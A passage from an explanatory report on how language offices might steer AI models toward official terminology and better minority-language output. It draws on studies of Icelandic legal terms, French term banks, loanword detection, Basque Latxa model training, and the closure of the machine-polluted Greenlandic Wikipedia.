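A term list can change a model's wording without any new training, which matters for Iceland because it cannot make a foreign company train its models differently. Anyone who runs a translation or writing service can give the model the official terms along with each request. Translation systems now use nearly all the supplied terms when translating single sentences, though they do worse on long documents. Without a supplied list, the best of 34 systems in a 2025 test of Icelandic legal terms produced the official term only a little over half the time.

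### How software imposes a term

France's official term for a sports coach is *entraîneur*, so a good translation of "The two new coaches, Anne and Marie, arrived by coach" would be *Les deux nouvelles entraîneuses, Anne et Marie, sont arrivées en car*. Software can push a model towards the official term in several ways, and each can cause errors in this translation.

The simplest way to apply an official term list is to put matching entries in the prompt. For a sentence about women coaches arriving by coach, the software finds the term-bank entry for "coach" and adds a line such as "coach = *entraîneur*" to the translation request. But the search matches both uses of "coach" without distinguishing the trainers from the bus. A weak model might therefore write that the women arrived *en entraîneur*. A stronger one will probably avoid that mistake, but it may still write *coachs* for the trainers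 despite the entry.

Software can also force a word into the text during generation. It can raise the probabilities of the tokens that make up *entraîneur*, or keep several partial translations and accept only one that contains the word. If it uses only the dictionary form, the result is *les deux nouvelles entraîneur*, where the noun is masculine singular but the sentence needs a feminine plural. Swapping the word into a finished translation causes the same problem. A list of permitted forms solves this for French, but the problem is harder in Icelandic, where nouns have many more forms.

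Fine-tuning the model on translations that contain the official terms makes those terms more likely in similar sentences. The model can learn the plural and the feminine from the examples, and it needs no list afterwards. But a model fine-tuned on sports reports may also write *entraîneuses* when Anne and Marie are business coaches. Fine-tuned models also go out of date, so one that had learned *ordiphone* for "smartphone" would keep writing it after the French Commission gave the word up, until someone retrained the model.

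Liu, Ouzzani and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Global AI Inclusivity*, compared prompting, word replacement and forced generation on AI terms in five languages, including French. Prompting consistently improved the translations. The models were older, but newer models generally follow instructions better, so prompting has probably become more attractive since. It also suits a language office, which can change an entry and have the new term in use the same day.

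All these examples involve translation, where the software uses the English sentence to select entries from the term list. When someone asks a chatbot in French to draft a club newsletter, there is no English sentence to use. The software has to predict which terms the draft will need, or check the finished draft for English words and replace them.

### Icelandic terms from European law

The European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement extends much of the European Union's law to Iceland, and Iceland's foreign ministry translates about 9,000 pages related to it each year. Consistent terms matter because using different words for the same thing can suggest a difference in legal meaning. The ministry's translators complained that machine translation often lacked the correct terms.

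In *Automated Evaluation for Terminology Translation Related to the EEA Agreement*, Hauksdóttir and Steingrímsson (2025) tested 34 translation systems on 256 English sentences from 32 regulations and two directives. The sentences contained 408 terms from science, technology, economics and society. They looked up each term's standard translation on the official Icelandic EEA website, then used software to check whether each system's output contained it in any inflected form.

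A former ministry translator also judged the terms in 50 of the sentences, the same 50 for every system, and gave credit for other acceptable translations.

| System | Standard term found by software | Term accepted by the translator |
|---|---|---|
| Online-G (an unnamed online service) | 55.9% | 79.6% |
| Erlendur (Miðeind) | 53.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 72.0% |
| Claude 4 | 38.5% | 60.2% |
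| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 57.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.8% | 35.5% |
| Mistral Medium | 18.9% | 30.1% |

Several small models scored close to zero.

Someone choosing a translation system would care more about the translator's judgement, but the software's count is more useful to a language planner, because a correct synonym makes a good translation without spreading the official term. The count is somewhat too low, however, because the lists of accepted forms seem to have had gaps. Judging from the translator's percentages, the 50 sentences contained only about 93 terms, so the differences among the top three systems could be due to chance.

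Hauksdóttir and Steingrímsson did not classify the errors, so their results do not show how often a system picked the wrong sense, invented a word or kept the English one. Much of the apparent failure was harmless, since the translator accepted 117 translations that were not on the lists, mainly synonyms and rephrasings of multi-word terms. Even so, the two best systems got every term right in only 64 per cent of the 50 sentences, so someone would have to correct at least one term in about one sentence in three.

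Online-G's first place is odd, because it came 24th of 33 in the same year's general translation contest. Hauksdóttir and Steingrímsson suspect that its developers trained it on translated EEA documents, which make up a substantial part of a public collection of English and Icelandic text. If so, planners could teach a system official terms by publishing official translations in bulk. But the training data may also have included some of the test sentences, in which case the system would do worse on new laws. Hauksdóttir and Steingrímsson plan to test newly coined terms, which should help settle the question.

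### Competitions that supply the terms

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest in which systems receive a dictionary along with the text. In 2025, the systems translated under three conditions: with no dictionary, with a dictionary of the proper terms, and with a dictionary of words drawn at random from the text. The random dictionary is a control for testing whether the terms themselves help or whether any extra information would.

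According to WMT (2026), the 2025 systems used the terms almost perfectly in single sentences but much less reliably across whole documents. They also had difficulty combining accurate terms with good overall translation. In a long document, there are more chances for a system to miss a listed term or switch between two words for the same thing.

Teams built the systems behind these results for the contest, and ordinary small models did far worse. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) reports that small versions of two open models, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, used about 40 to 55 per cent of the proper terms. With the random dictionary, they used 77 to 96 per cent of the words. This higher figure is a poor measure of how well the models follow a dictionary, because most of the random words were everyday ones that they would probably have chosen anyway. Lingua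 Custodi then fine-tuned the models and trained them further with rewards for good answers. After this training, the models used more of the terms in both conditions, while the general quality of the translations stayed about the same.

*Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (Gebeşce, Safa and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent contest with stronger models and a harder problem. Forty-three trained annotators marked the technical terms in 3,300 pairs of English and Turkish sentences on mathematics, physics and computer science, and corrected the Turkish terms using an online term database. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, then had to replace wrong terms. They received the correct term as a hint, often without the suffixes that the Turkish sentence required.

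This was the hardest of the contest's three tasks. The models tended to revert to their usual term even though the hint supplied the one to use, and they fell well short of human experts. Part of the difficulty is Turkish grammar. A hint may give *motor* ("engine") where the sentence needs *motorlarda* ("in the engines"), and the scoring accepted only an exact match. In their own quality checks, the annotators scored only 0.68 out of 1 on correcting terms, so a low score does not always mean that a model failed to follow the hint.

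In another task, systems had to find and correct the wrong terms in a sentence without being told where they were. Small models fine-tuned for this task beat the best general models. This is encouraging for a language office with a modest budget, but the scores measured how closely the whole sentence matched the corrected version, so a general model that fixed the terms and also rewrote the rest would have lost points for the rewriting. Gebeşce and colleagues also found that systems with rigid rules for inserting database entries often produced less fluent Turkish.

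The term database also had mistakes. The annotators' comments led to 294 suggested changes. Most were additional synonyms, but 37 concerned typing errors and 21 definite errors. Software can copy a faulty entry into thousands of documents, whereas a person looking it up might notice the problem. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) found that unreliable material in the prompt made models translate worse, including on a WMT terminology test. In a similar test with idioms, such material also significantly affected Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model than most in the study.

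The 2026 WMT contest includes translation from Spanish into Basque and from English into Polish. It also scores whether the terms fit grammatically in their sentences, so that a system gains less from inserting the right word with the wrong ending.

### Recognizing a loanword

A writing assistant that replaces English words in a finished draft must first recognize them. In *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?*, Sousa Silva and Ahmadi (2025) asked three language models to list the loanwords in sentences from ten languages, and fine-tuned several encoders for the same task.

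The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the loanwords that a model found with the share of the words it listed that were loanwords. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | French | Icelandic | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

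The language models often listed names such as NASA. They also had trouble separating loanwords from code-switching, where a speaker changes language mid-sentence. When the prompt included an explanation of the difference, they classified "deal" in the French phrase *un bon deal* as a non-loanword, although people who speak only French use the word.

Some of the low scores probably come from disagreement about what a loanword is. Giving the models a historical definition, under which any word that was ever borrowed counts, lowered the average score from 0.40 to 0.34. The annotators had focused on words that speakers today perceive as borrowed, so a model with more information about the history of French could list more loanwords and score worse. The encoders were trained on other sentences labeled by the same annotators, so they could learn which kinds of words those annotators counted as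 loanwords.

A language office would want the same advantage, because it decides for itself which words need replacing. The Royal Spanish Academy, for example, accepts "influencer" and would not want an assistant to flag it. The results suggest that an office should train a small detector on its own decisions instead of asking a chatbot what counts as a loanword. A word list can't replace the detector. Álvarez-Mellado cites earlier attempts to find anglicisms in Spanish by dictionary lookup alone, which scored only 0.26 and 0.47.

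Luxembourgish is a harder case because it borrows heavily from French and German and adapts the words to its own spelling and grammar. *Do LLMs Know What Luxembourgish Borrows?* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) tested whether three open models could classify a marked word in a news sentence as native or as a loan from French, German or English. The models were correct between 24.5 and 34.7 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 25 per cent. The smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, labelled almost a third of the words English, although the test contained no English loanwords.

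Hosseini-Kivanani then added information about each word to the prompt, including its source language, how Luxembourgish had adapted it, and similar words. Accuracy rose to between 71 and 81 per cent. A general list of 19 borrowing patterns, the same for every word, helped very little. Software that uses a term bank should therefore select the few entries that matter for a sentence rather than give the model a general guide to the language.

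The added information often gave the answer away, so the improvement does not mean that the models had learned to recognize Luxembourgish loanwords. The answer key also came from an automatic method that used some of the same patterns. More surprisingly, the models still got a fifth or more of the words wrong. The two larger models did worse than the smallest, mainly because they labeled more native words as borrowed. Hosseini-Kivanani suggests that they relied more on what they had learned in training and less on the prompt. This resembles the Turkish result, where much larger models tended to use familiar terms instead of the ones in the hints.

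### Official French terms without a request

Most people who write with a chatbot never mention official terms, so the terms it uses by default matter most. None of these studies measures how often a model writes *courriel* instead of "mail", or *infox* instead of "fake news", when a French speaker asks for an ordinary text. The available evidence is only indirect.

For *ConLoan*, Ahmadi, Hess and colleagues (2025) had annotators replace loanwords with native words in real sentences from ten languages. The researchers then calculated each version's surprisal, a number that rises as a sentence becomes less probable under a language model. For Llama 3.1, the average in French was 137.2 with the loanwords and 138.2 with the native words. A difference of one means that the loanword version was typically almost three times as probable. In Icelandic the difference was almost four, which makes the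 loanword version about fifty times as probable. Spanish was the only language in which the native versions had a slightly lower average surprisal.

Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that models prefer loanwords, but their test could have produced this result even without such a preference. People had written the original sentences with loanwords, while the versions with native words were edited copies, some of which sounded awkward. The originals may also have been in the model's training data. A fair test would include sentences that people had written with native words and that were then edited to use loanwords. The annotators' native words were also not necessarily official terms, and many of the loanwords, especially in Icelandic, came from Latin rather than English.

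Liu and colleagues used Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google Translate to translate AI terms into five languages. In most of the languages, all three systems agreed on only about 15 per cent of the terms. Systems that disagree this often cannot all be using the official terms. They may have become more consistent since then, but they could be consistently using unofficial terms.

This might happen with their own dictionary, which contains 6,527 French translations, many written by online workers and selected by GPT-4o. A developer who needs a ready-made list of French AI terms could easily adopt it, whether or not the Commission has approved the same words.

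Researchers could measure unprompted use without much difficulty by asking several chatbots for French emails, news reports and product descriptions, then calculating the implantation coefficient of each official term. The prompts would have to describe the subject without using the official term or its competitor, since a model tends to repeat the words in its prompt. Running the test separately for users in France and Quebec would show whether the models distinguish between the two.

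### What the French and Quebec term banks could supply

FranceTerme and Quebec's *Grand dictionnaire terminologique* already contain much of what a writing assistant needs. Their definitions could help a model work out whether "coach" means a sports trainer or a bus, and the software can use their foreign equivalents to identify which entries to look up. San Martín describes systems that retrieve entries from a term bank as "terminology-augmented generation". He also points out that many people now find it more convenient to ask a chatbot for a term than to search a term bank, because they can explain the context and ask further questions. A term bank available only on its own website may therefore lose readers even if its entries are excellent.

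Anyone can search the two term banks online, but a company needs a licence to copy a whole collection into its product. Iceland settled this in advance by releasing its language material for commercial use. The Commission has approved French words for AI terms, such as *instruction* for "prompt", but approval alone does not put an official term into a model.

The two lists also differ on some terms, such as "fan fiction", so an assistant for French speakers would have to take into account which country a text is for.

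The French state could begin with its own software, since its staff must already use official terms. A ministry that buys a writing assistant could require the supplier to connect it to FranceTerme, so that it suggests *mégadonnées* whenever an official types "big data". Quebec's public bodies could do the same with the terms they must use.

### How much a default could change

A simple calculation shows why a model's usual choice matters. Suppose that language models draft 40 per cent of all text that mentions some concept, and people write the other 60 per cent themselves. People use the official term 60 per cent of the time, but the models use it only 10 per cent of the time. Overall use is then:

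(0.4 × 10%) + (0.6 × 60%) = 4% + 36% = 40%

If developers raised the models' rate to 90 per cent and people changed nothing, the result would be:

(0.4 × 90%) + (0.6 × 60%) = 36% + 36% = 72%

Persuading people could not achieve as much. No language office has come close to persuading every writer to always use the official term, and even if one did, overall use would reach only 64 per cent if the models stayed at 10 per cent.

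These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first, the share of text that models draft. If that share were only 5 per cent, the same change in the models' behaviour would raise overall use by four points instead of 32. The calculation also assumes that all the models behave alike, that both kinds of text mention the concept equally often, that people leave the model's word in place, and that they do not start using it in their own writing.

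Imitation would strengthen the effect of the default. If repeatedly seeing the official term in drafts raised people's own rate of using it from 60 to 70 per cent, overall use would reach 78 per cent. If repeated use of the English word in drafts lowered that rate to 50 per cent, overall use would drop to 34 per cent. Yakura and colleagues' guessing game suggests that people pick up a chatbot's words, at least for a few minutes.

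Editing would weaken the effect of the default. If people changed half of the official terms in the models' drafts back to the English word, overall use would fall from 72 to 54 per cent. They would probably keep *logiciel* ("software"), since it is already the normal French word, and replace *mot-dièse* ("hashtag"), which never caught on. A default is therefore likely to help most with terms that people know and accept but do not always think of, and least with those they have already rejected.

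## Basque: training a language model for a small language

HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country, has trained existing models further on Basque text, which changes the models themselves, unlike giving them official terms with each request. The resulting models, called Latxa, are far better at Basque than the English-centred models they started from. In 2025, Basque speakers rated the largest model's language about as highly as that of two leading commercial chatbots. But few people use Latxa, and nobody seems to have measured whether it writes more idiomatic Basque, with less Spanish or English influence.

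### A shared written standard

Basque authors long wrote in several dialects with different spellings. In 1968 Euskaltzaindia, the Basque language academy, adopted the basis of a unified written standard, *euskara batua*, which draws mostly on the central dialects. Basque became an official language alongside Spanish in the Basque Autonomous Community in 1979, and the standard then spread through schools, public television and the press. Many pupils came from Spanish-speaking homes and spoke no Basque dialect before learning the standard.

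There is much less evidence on individual official terms. In a review about Quebec, Quirion lists a 2008 study by Loinaz Beristain among those that counted competing terms in written texts, but he does not report its findings.

Standard Basque probably makes a model easier to train, because a small collection of text repeats the same forms instead of varying by dialect. The model then gets less practice with the dialects. In *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026), a model rewrote standard Basque in the Western dialect. Most of the results followed the dialect's grammar, but the model invented a few words, such as *totame* for *tomate* ("tomato"), and sometimes added a case ending to a noun that should not have one.

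### Collecting and filtering the text

Basque makes up 0.035 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, compared with 46 per cent for English and 4.6 per cent for Spanish. For the first Latxa models, Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024), in *Latxa*, combined seven collections of Basque text:

| Source | Millions of words before cleaning | Millions of words kept |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX (web pages) | 622 | 541 |
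| EusCrawl (33 news sites) | 411 | 359 |
| HPLT (web pages) | 1,550 | 120 |
| Colossal OSCAR (web pages) | 283 | 105 |
| Wikipedia | 54 | 51 |
| *Egunkaria* (daily newspaper) | 40 | 39 |
| Booktegi (books) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 2,960 | 1,220 |

They first removed duplicates, keeping the copy from the most carefully edited source. They then discarded documents that looked like junk, using rules adapted to Basque, such as one on average word length. They used other software to remove text in the wrong language and give each remaining document a quality score. HPLT, which its creators had released without any cleaning, lost 92 per cent of its words.

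A language office should take an interest in this step, because the choice of sources largely decides whose Basque the model imitates. About a third of the final text came from news organizations, whose editors generally follow standard Basque. This collection ends in 2023, but cleaning later web text may become harder as machine-written pages accumulate.

### Continuing the training of an English model

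Training a large model from scratch on 1.2 billion words would not work well, so HiTZ used continued pretraining, which means further training an existing model on a large body of text in one language. The procedure is the same as in the original training, but the model starts with what it has already learned, mostly from English.

HiTZ started from Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Basque made up less than 0.005 per cent of Llama 2's original training text. HiTZ trained the models further on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque and 0.9 billion tokens of English. Each model processed 10 billion tokens in this further training, so it went through the material about twice.

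The largest model took 30,266 hours of processor time. *Latxa euskarazko hizkuntza-eredua* (Pérez, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2025) gives this as 180 weeks on a single graphics processor, but the team had 256 processors on an Italian supercomputer, which reduces it to about five days. HiTZ's *Annual Report 2025* values 900,000 hours on newer processors at €2.2 million, or about €2.44 an hour. At that price, the computing for all three models would have cost roughly €82,000, less than 2% of the centre's annual budget of €4.61 million. This leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and Meta's spending on Llama 2.

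Etxaniz and colleagues also made four multiple-choice tests from Basque exams and quizzes. Because people wrote the questions in Basque, the tests avoid the translation errors that spoiled several Icelandic tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Guessing | Llama 2 (70B) | Latxa (70B) | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque proficiency exams | 25.0 | 24.2 | 60.7 | 56.7 |
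| Reading comprehension | 25.8 | 27.8 | 50.6 | 75.9 |
| Trivia | 26.6 | 38.4 | 62.5 | 73.1 |
| Public service exams | 25.0 | 33.1 | 51.9 | 70.2 |

The proficiency questions come from exams for the official certificate of advanced Basque, so they test standard Basque directly. Latxa did better than OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on these questions and on trivia about language and literature. It did far worse on mathematics and computing questions, scoring 47 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo's 85. Etxaniz and colleagues conclude that Latxa was more proficient in Basque, while GPT-4 Turbo had stronger general abilities that it could apply in any language.

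Larger starting models also gave much better results. With the same Basque text, the smallest Latxa averaged 41 per cent over seven sets of tests, the middle one 50 and the largest 61. Developers may therefore be able to improve a small language's model without new text, by building on a better English model when one becomes available.

### What is lost without English

To test what English contributes when the aim is better Basque, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained several models on Basque alone and on a mixture with 20 per cent English (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*). The table gives average scores on the four Basque tests.

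| Starting model | Before | Basque only | Basque and English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 27.4 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 29.5 | 35.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 42.2 | 46.0 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 42.3 | 54.8 | 55.8 |

The two versions of each model predicted new Basque text about equally well. Training on English had not improved the models' Basque, so the difference in scores had to come from something else.

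Each test gives a model a few questions with answers, from which it must work out how to answer a new one. Elhady and colleagues measured this ability separately with puzzles that contain no words. For example, after seeing that "85, 24, 63" leads to 85 and "29, 47, 79" to 79, the model has to pick the largest number from a new list. The smaller Llama 2 solved 45 per cent of the puzzles before the Basque training, 43 per cent after training on the mixture, and only 20 per cent after training on Basque alone.

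Most of the damage happened in the first few steps of Basque-only training, when the score on the puzzles fell almost to zero. The score later recovered only partly. The sudden change of language altered the model's parameters much more than the mixture did. Including English in just the first tenth of training was enough to avoid the problem, and the model trained this way averaged 35.1 on the Basque tests.

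So a model trained without English keeps its Basque but loses some of its ability to work out a task. With Llama 3.1 the loss was only about one point, so English may matter less with newer starting models.

### Teaching the model to answer requests

The 2024 Latxa models could continue a text but had not been trained as chatbots. To turn such a model into a chatbot, developers fine-tune it on instructions, which are example requests with good answers. No large collection of these existed in Basque.

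Orai, a Basque language technology centre, machine-translated English training data into Basque. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi, 2024) describes training Llama 3.1 (8B) first on 521 million words of Basque, with some English, and then on 518,000 translated instructions. A native speaker judged the model's answers to 100 requests in Basque. It answered 23 correctly, compared with 6 for Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1. Further training on 61,000 translated pairs of better and worse answers raised the score to 30. Meta's version answered 91 correctly when given the same requests in English.

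The Basque text was essential. Without it, the translated instructions alone produced 14 correct answers.

HiTZ then investigated what is needed to build a Basque chatbot. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Sainz, Perez and colleagues started with three versions of Llama 3.1 (8B): the basic model, the basic model after continued pretraining in Basque, and Meta's chat version. They trained these on different combinations of Basque text, English instructions and Basque instructions, producing 17 new models.

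The researchers had the chat version of Llama 3.1 write both the instructions and the answers in English, and used a million of them. Their own Basque-trained model then translated these into Basque. Taking the instructions from a stronger commercial system might have given better results, but any improvement could then have come from the new models copying that system.

The Basque text again made the largest difference, adding up to 12 points to the average test score. Starting from Meta's chat version, which could already answer requests in English, also worked better than starting from a base model. Models trained on English instructions did about as well as those trained on Basque ones, and training on both gave the most consistent results. Sainz and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter chatbot on only Basque text and English instructions, and it still learned to answer requests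 in Basque.

### What Basque speakers preferred

Sainz and colleagues also invited any Basque speaker to compare the models in a two-week "arena". Participants typed a request, saw answers from two models, and said which had the better content and which had the better Basque, or that they were equal. About 1,680 people made 12,890 comparisons. Most had a degree and a high or native level of Basque.

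The table gives the scores that Sainz and colleagues calculated from these choices, along with each model's average on nine sets of tests.

| Model | Content | Language | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 chat version (8B) | 766 | 783 | 50.8 |
| + Basque text, English instructions | 1,031 | 1,036 | 62.3 |
| + Basque text, Basque instructions | 1,045 | 1,034 | 61.5 |
| + Basque text, both kinds of instructions | 1,047 | 1,038 | 62.4 |
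| Latxa (70B) | 1,127 | 1,083 | 77.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,150 | 1,082 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1,183 | 1,093 | 81.5 |

On the usual scale for such contests, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. If Sainz and colleagues used that scale, readers who had a preference would choose the best small model's Basque over the original Llama's about 81 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o's over the large Latxa's only 51 per cent of the time. The margins of error for the top three language scores overlap, so readers had no clear favourite among those three. GPT-4o had a larger lead over the large Latxa in content, where readers would choose it about 58 per cent of the time.

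The organizers offered prizes for taking part, and some people clicked through comparisons just to win one. Sainz and colleagues banned those they detected. Any they missed would tend to pull the models' scores together, which might hide a real difference among the best models.

Latxa had meanwhile lost its lead on the proficiency exams. The new 70-billion-parameter model scored 68 per cent, higher than its predecessor, but GPT-4o scored 74 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82. Commercial developers had overtaken the first Latxa within about eight months. On questions about the Basque Country, Latxa still scored higher than GPT-4o (78 per cent against 75) but lower than Claude (80).

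### More idiomatic Basque or only better test scores

A high average on Basque tests does not necessarily mean good Basque. In Corral and colleagues' comparison, the large Llama 3.1 (70B) had the best average, 66 per cent, with no special training in Basque. But one of the twelve tests checks whether a model rates a correct sentence above a faulty one, and there the large Llama scored only 68 per cent, when guessing would give 50. The smallest Latxa scored 89. The large Llama could evidently understand Basque questions well enough to answer them despite a poor grasp of Basque grammar.

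Continued pretraining improves a model's Basque, even when the model is very small. HiTZ's *Latxa Qwen3.5 4B* reports results on the same grammar test for more recent versions of Latxa, built on 4-billion-parameter models from the Chinese Qwen family. After training in Basque, one model's score rose from 56 to 90 per cent and a newer one's from 71 to 92. Together with the readers' ratings, these results are good evidence that Latxa writes much more correct Basque than the models it starts from.

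A Basque sentence can follow every rule of the standard language and still be unidiomatic because it is structured like a Spanish one. Neither the exams nor the grammar test would lower the model's score for that. The readers in the arena could have noticed, but they only chose between two answers and did not mark what was wrong with either. Almost all Basque speakers also speak Spanish or French, so some may not notice Spanish phrasing that they use themselves. Valentini and colleagues' German reader also found little wrong with text that software classified as translated.

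Their method would suit Basque well. Researchers could apply it to the answers that Llama, Latxa and the commercial chatbots give to the same requests. They could also count how often each model uses the official Basque term rather than a competing Spanish or English loanword. People should check at least some of the results, because automatic judges tend to be too generous. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like models sound in 47 language varieties, found that AI judges overestimated improvements compared with human raters.

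### What the starting model and translated data carry over

Latxa inherits Llama's parameters, and Llama 2 seemed to pass through English even when it translated from French to Chinese. Elhady and colleagues found that mixing English into the training data protects a model's abilities by keeping it close to its starting point, so the mixture may also preserve English patterns. But models trained on the mixture predicted Basque text about as well as those trained on Basque alone, so any harm to their Basque was too small to show up in that measure.

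There is a little evidence from Galician. *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician* (2024) continued the training of two models, one originally trained only on English and the other on many languages. Six people then judged 60 texts from each. The model that started from English made slightly fewer errors of form. The study and the models were small, but the result does not support the idea that starting from English must spoil the output.

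The same study found that human writing was another source of unidiomatic text. The Galician models repeated errors of form already present in texts by human authors, and made them more often. Latxa probably does something similar, since Basque news sites and web pages must contain a good deal of phrasing influenced by Spanish. More training on such text would bring a model closer to Basque as people now write it, including some of the Spanish influence.

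Valentini and colleagues suggest that German and Spanish show more English influence because they resemble English, which could make English patterns harder for a model to suppress. If they are right, Basque, which has no known relatives, may be better protected from English than Spanish is, but they did not test Basque.

Machine-translated instructions are a more obvious risk, because fine-tuning shapes the answers that users read. Orai's 518,000 instructions contain about 118 million words, equal to more than a fifth of its whole Basque collection. GPT-4 wrote many of the English originals, so the Basque model could reproduce patterns from GPT-4's writing as well as from machine translation. A literal translation can also miss what a word implies. *Lost in Translation* (2023) gives the example of the dove, a symbol of peace in English, whose Basque name, *uso*, is also an insult to a man's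 masculinity.

The arena is the best test of how much this matters, and the effect on language looks small. The model trained on translated Basque instructions scored 1,034 for language, and the one trained on English instructions scored 1,036. Readers apparently did not object to the language of the model trained on translations, although they might not notice when a word is used too often. Avoiding Basque instructions may not solve the problem, since a model can reproduce the structure of an English answer in Basque even without them.

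The practice has spread to speech. Sudupe, Hernáez Rioja and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Speech Language Model for Basque*, built a spoken assistant on Latxa and trained it on an English dataset translated into Basque and converted to synthetic speech. They measured the content, intelligibility and sound quality of its answers, but not whether a Basque speaker would phrase them that way.

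### A separate model or better data for commercial ones

HiTZ launched Latxa 3 in November 2026. It can look up current information and translate texts into 21 languages, as Goikoetxea (2026) reports in *Latxa 3k informazio eguneratua bilatu dezake eta testuak 21 hizkuntzatara itzul ditzake*. Berria's *Latxa 3* reports that more than 4,000 people had registered to use it, and that many Basques use ChatGPT, Gemini and other general chatbots. There seems to be no count of Basques who use these general chatbots. Around 800,000 adults speak Basque, so Latxa's registered users are at most about one in 200 of them. If one in 20 used a commercial chatbot, they would outnumber Latxa's registered users by ten to one.

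This is the strongest argument for giving Basque text to the large companies instead. If Latxa wrote one in 50 of the Basque texts that chatbots draft, perfecting its Basque would not change the other 49. Commercial models are also generally stronger, and people are unlikely to choose a weaker chatbot just for its Basque. In *Zertarako nahi dugu Latxa?* ("What do we want Latxa for?"), Aranberri Monasterio (2026) accepts that Latxa 3 is in many ways no match for ChatGPT or Claude, because a university centre cannot spend as much as Silicon Valley companies. She still thinks it is worth developing, partly because it is already good enough that Basques don't always have to rely on Californian chatbots for a decent answer.

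General models may also catch up in Basque without any help. Ezpeleta, who ranks models on their Basque, wrote in May 2026 that open models such as Qwen and Gemma were improving noticeably. Even so, the newer of the two Qwen models that HiTZ started from scored only 71 per cent on the grammar test before its Basque training, and about 20 points higher afterwards.

Basque text may be of little use to the companies that receive it. It made up about four fifths of the text for the first Latxa models, but the same collection would be only 0.04 per cent of a training run of 10 trillion tokens, and a company could leave it out of the next version without telling anyone. A supplier's newer model may also be worse in a small language, as Miðeind found in Iceland, and having a separate model protects Basque speakers against this. HiTZ can also fine-tune Latxa itself to use official Basque terms, whereas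 it would have to ask OpenAI to make that change to its own models.

Both approaches need Basque text, and collecting it is the hard part, so in practice the Basques do not have to choose between them. HiTZ has published its text collection, its tests and the preferences from the arena for anyone to use, including the companies. The preferences may be especially useful to the companies because they contain real requests from Basque speakers. *Euskorpora* (2026) describes a wider programme of Basque data for speech, translation and language models.

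It therefore makes sense to pay for text and tests first, and to keep retraining a separate model as long as that stays cheap. So far the method has worked well with new starting models. The 4-billion-parameter Latxa built on Qwen3.5 scored 62 per cent on the proficiency exams, slightly more than the first Latxa with 70 billion parameters. Matching the best commercial models takes more resources. In February 2026 a project to improve the Basque of the 70-billion-parameter model received 129,621 node hours on a supercomputer, where a node hour is one hour on one of its linked machines. EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque* acknowledges that Latxa needed further work to compete with the best closed models.

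The Spanish and Basque governments plan to invest €10.5 million by 2028 in securing a place for Basque in AI, according to Agence Bretagne Presse's *L'intelligence artificielle apprendra le basque* (2026). Participants at a conference in San Sebastián in October 2026 thought AI in the Basque Country had solid foundations but asked for a strategy (Goikoetxea, *Adimen artifizialak oinarri sendoa du Euskal Herrian, baina estrategia eskatu dute*, 2026). That strategy could include spreading the cost of a model across several languages. HiTZ trained one small model on Basque alone and another on Basque, Catalan and Galician, and the shared model did slightly better in Basque, averaging 66.9 per cent against 65.8.

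Many other small languages could not copy this approach. In *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, Pava, Mullaney and colleagues place Basque and 94 other languages in the second highest of five categories of digital support. More than 7,000 languages are in the two lowest categories, with little or no digital text. Sainz and colleagues chose Basque partly because it has just enough text to adapt a model, and they warn that their conclusions may not hold for languages with much less text.

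## Greenlandic: machine-written text in a small language's record

In September 2025 the committee that decides which languages have their own Wikipedia agreed to close the Greenlandic one. Most of its articles were short or unintelligible, and translation software had repeatedly filled it with nonsense. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers and much less digital text than Basque, so a modest amount of machine-written text can make up a large share of the Greenlandic a model learns from. Greenland's language secretariat, Oqaasileriffik, has tools that could help developers recognise bad Greenlandic, but it cannot remove such text from other people's websites.

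### An encyclopedia without Greenlandic writers

A committee member who signs as MF-W explained the decision in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and the site had hardly grown in the last five years. Nonsense text had come from translation programs, at first experimental Greenlandic ones and later general tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete it.

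Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so people who know no Greenlandic can paste in a translation without knowing whether it makes sense. On a large Wikipedia, other readers would soon notice a bad translation. The lack of Greenlandic writers therefore contributed at least as much to the problem as the software did. The committee member also mentioned a seemingly negative attitude to the site in Greenland and a risk that the site would harm the language.

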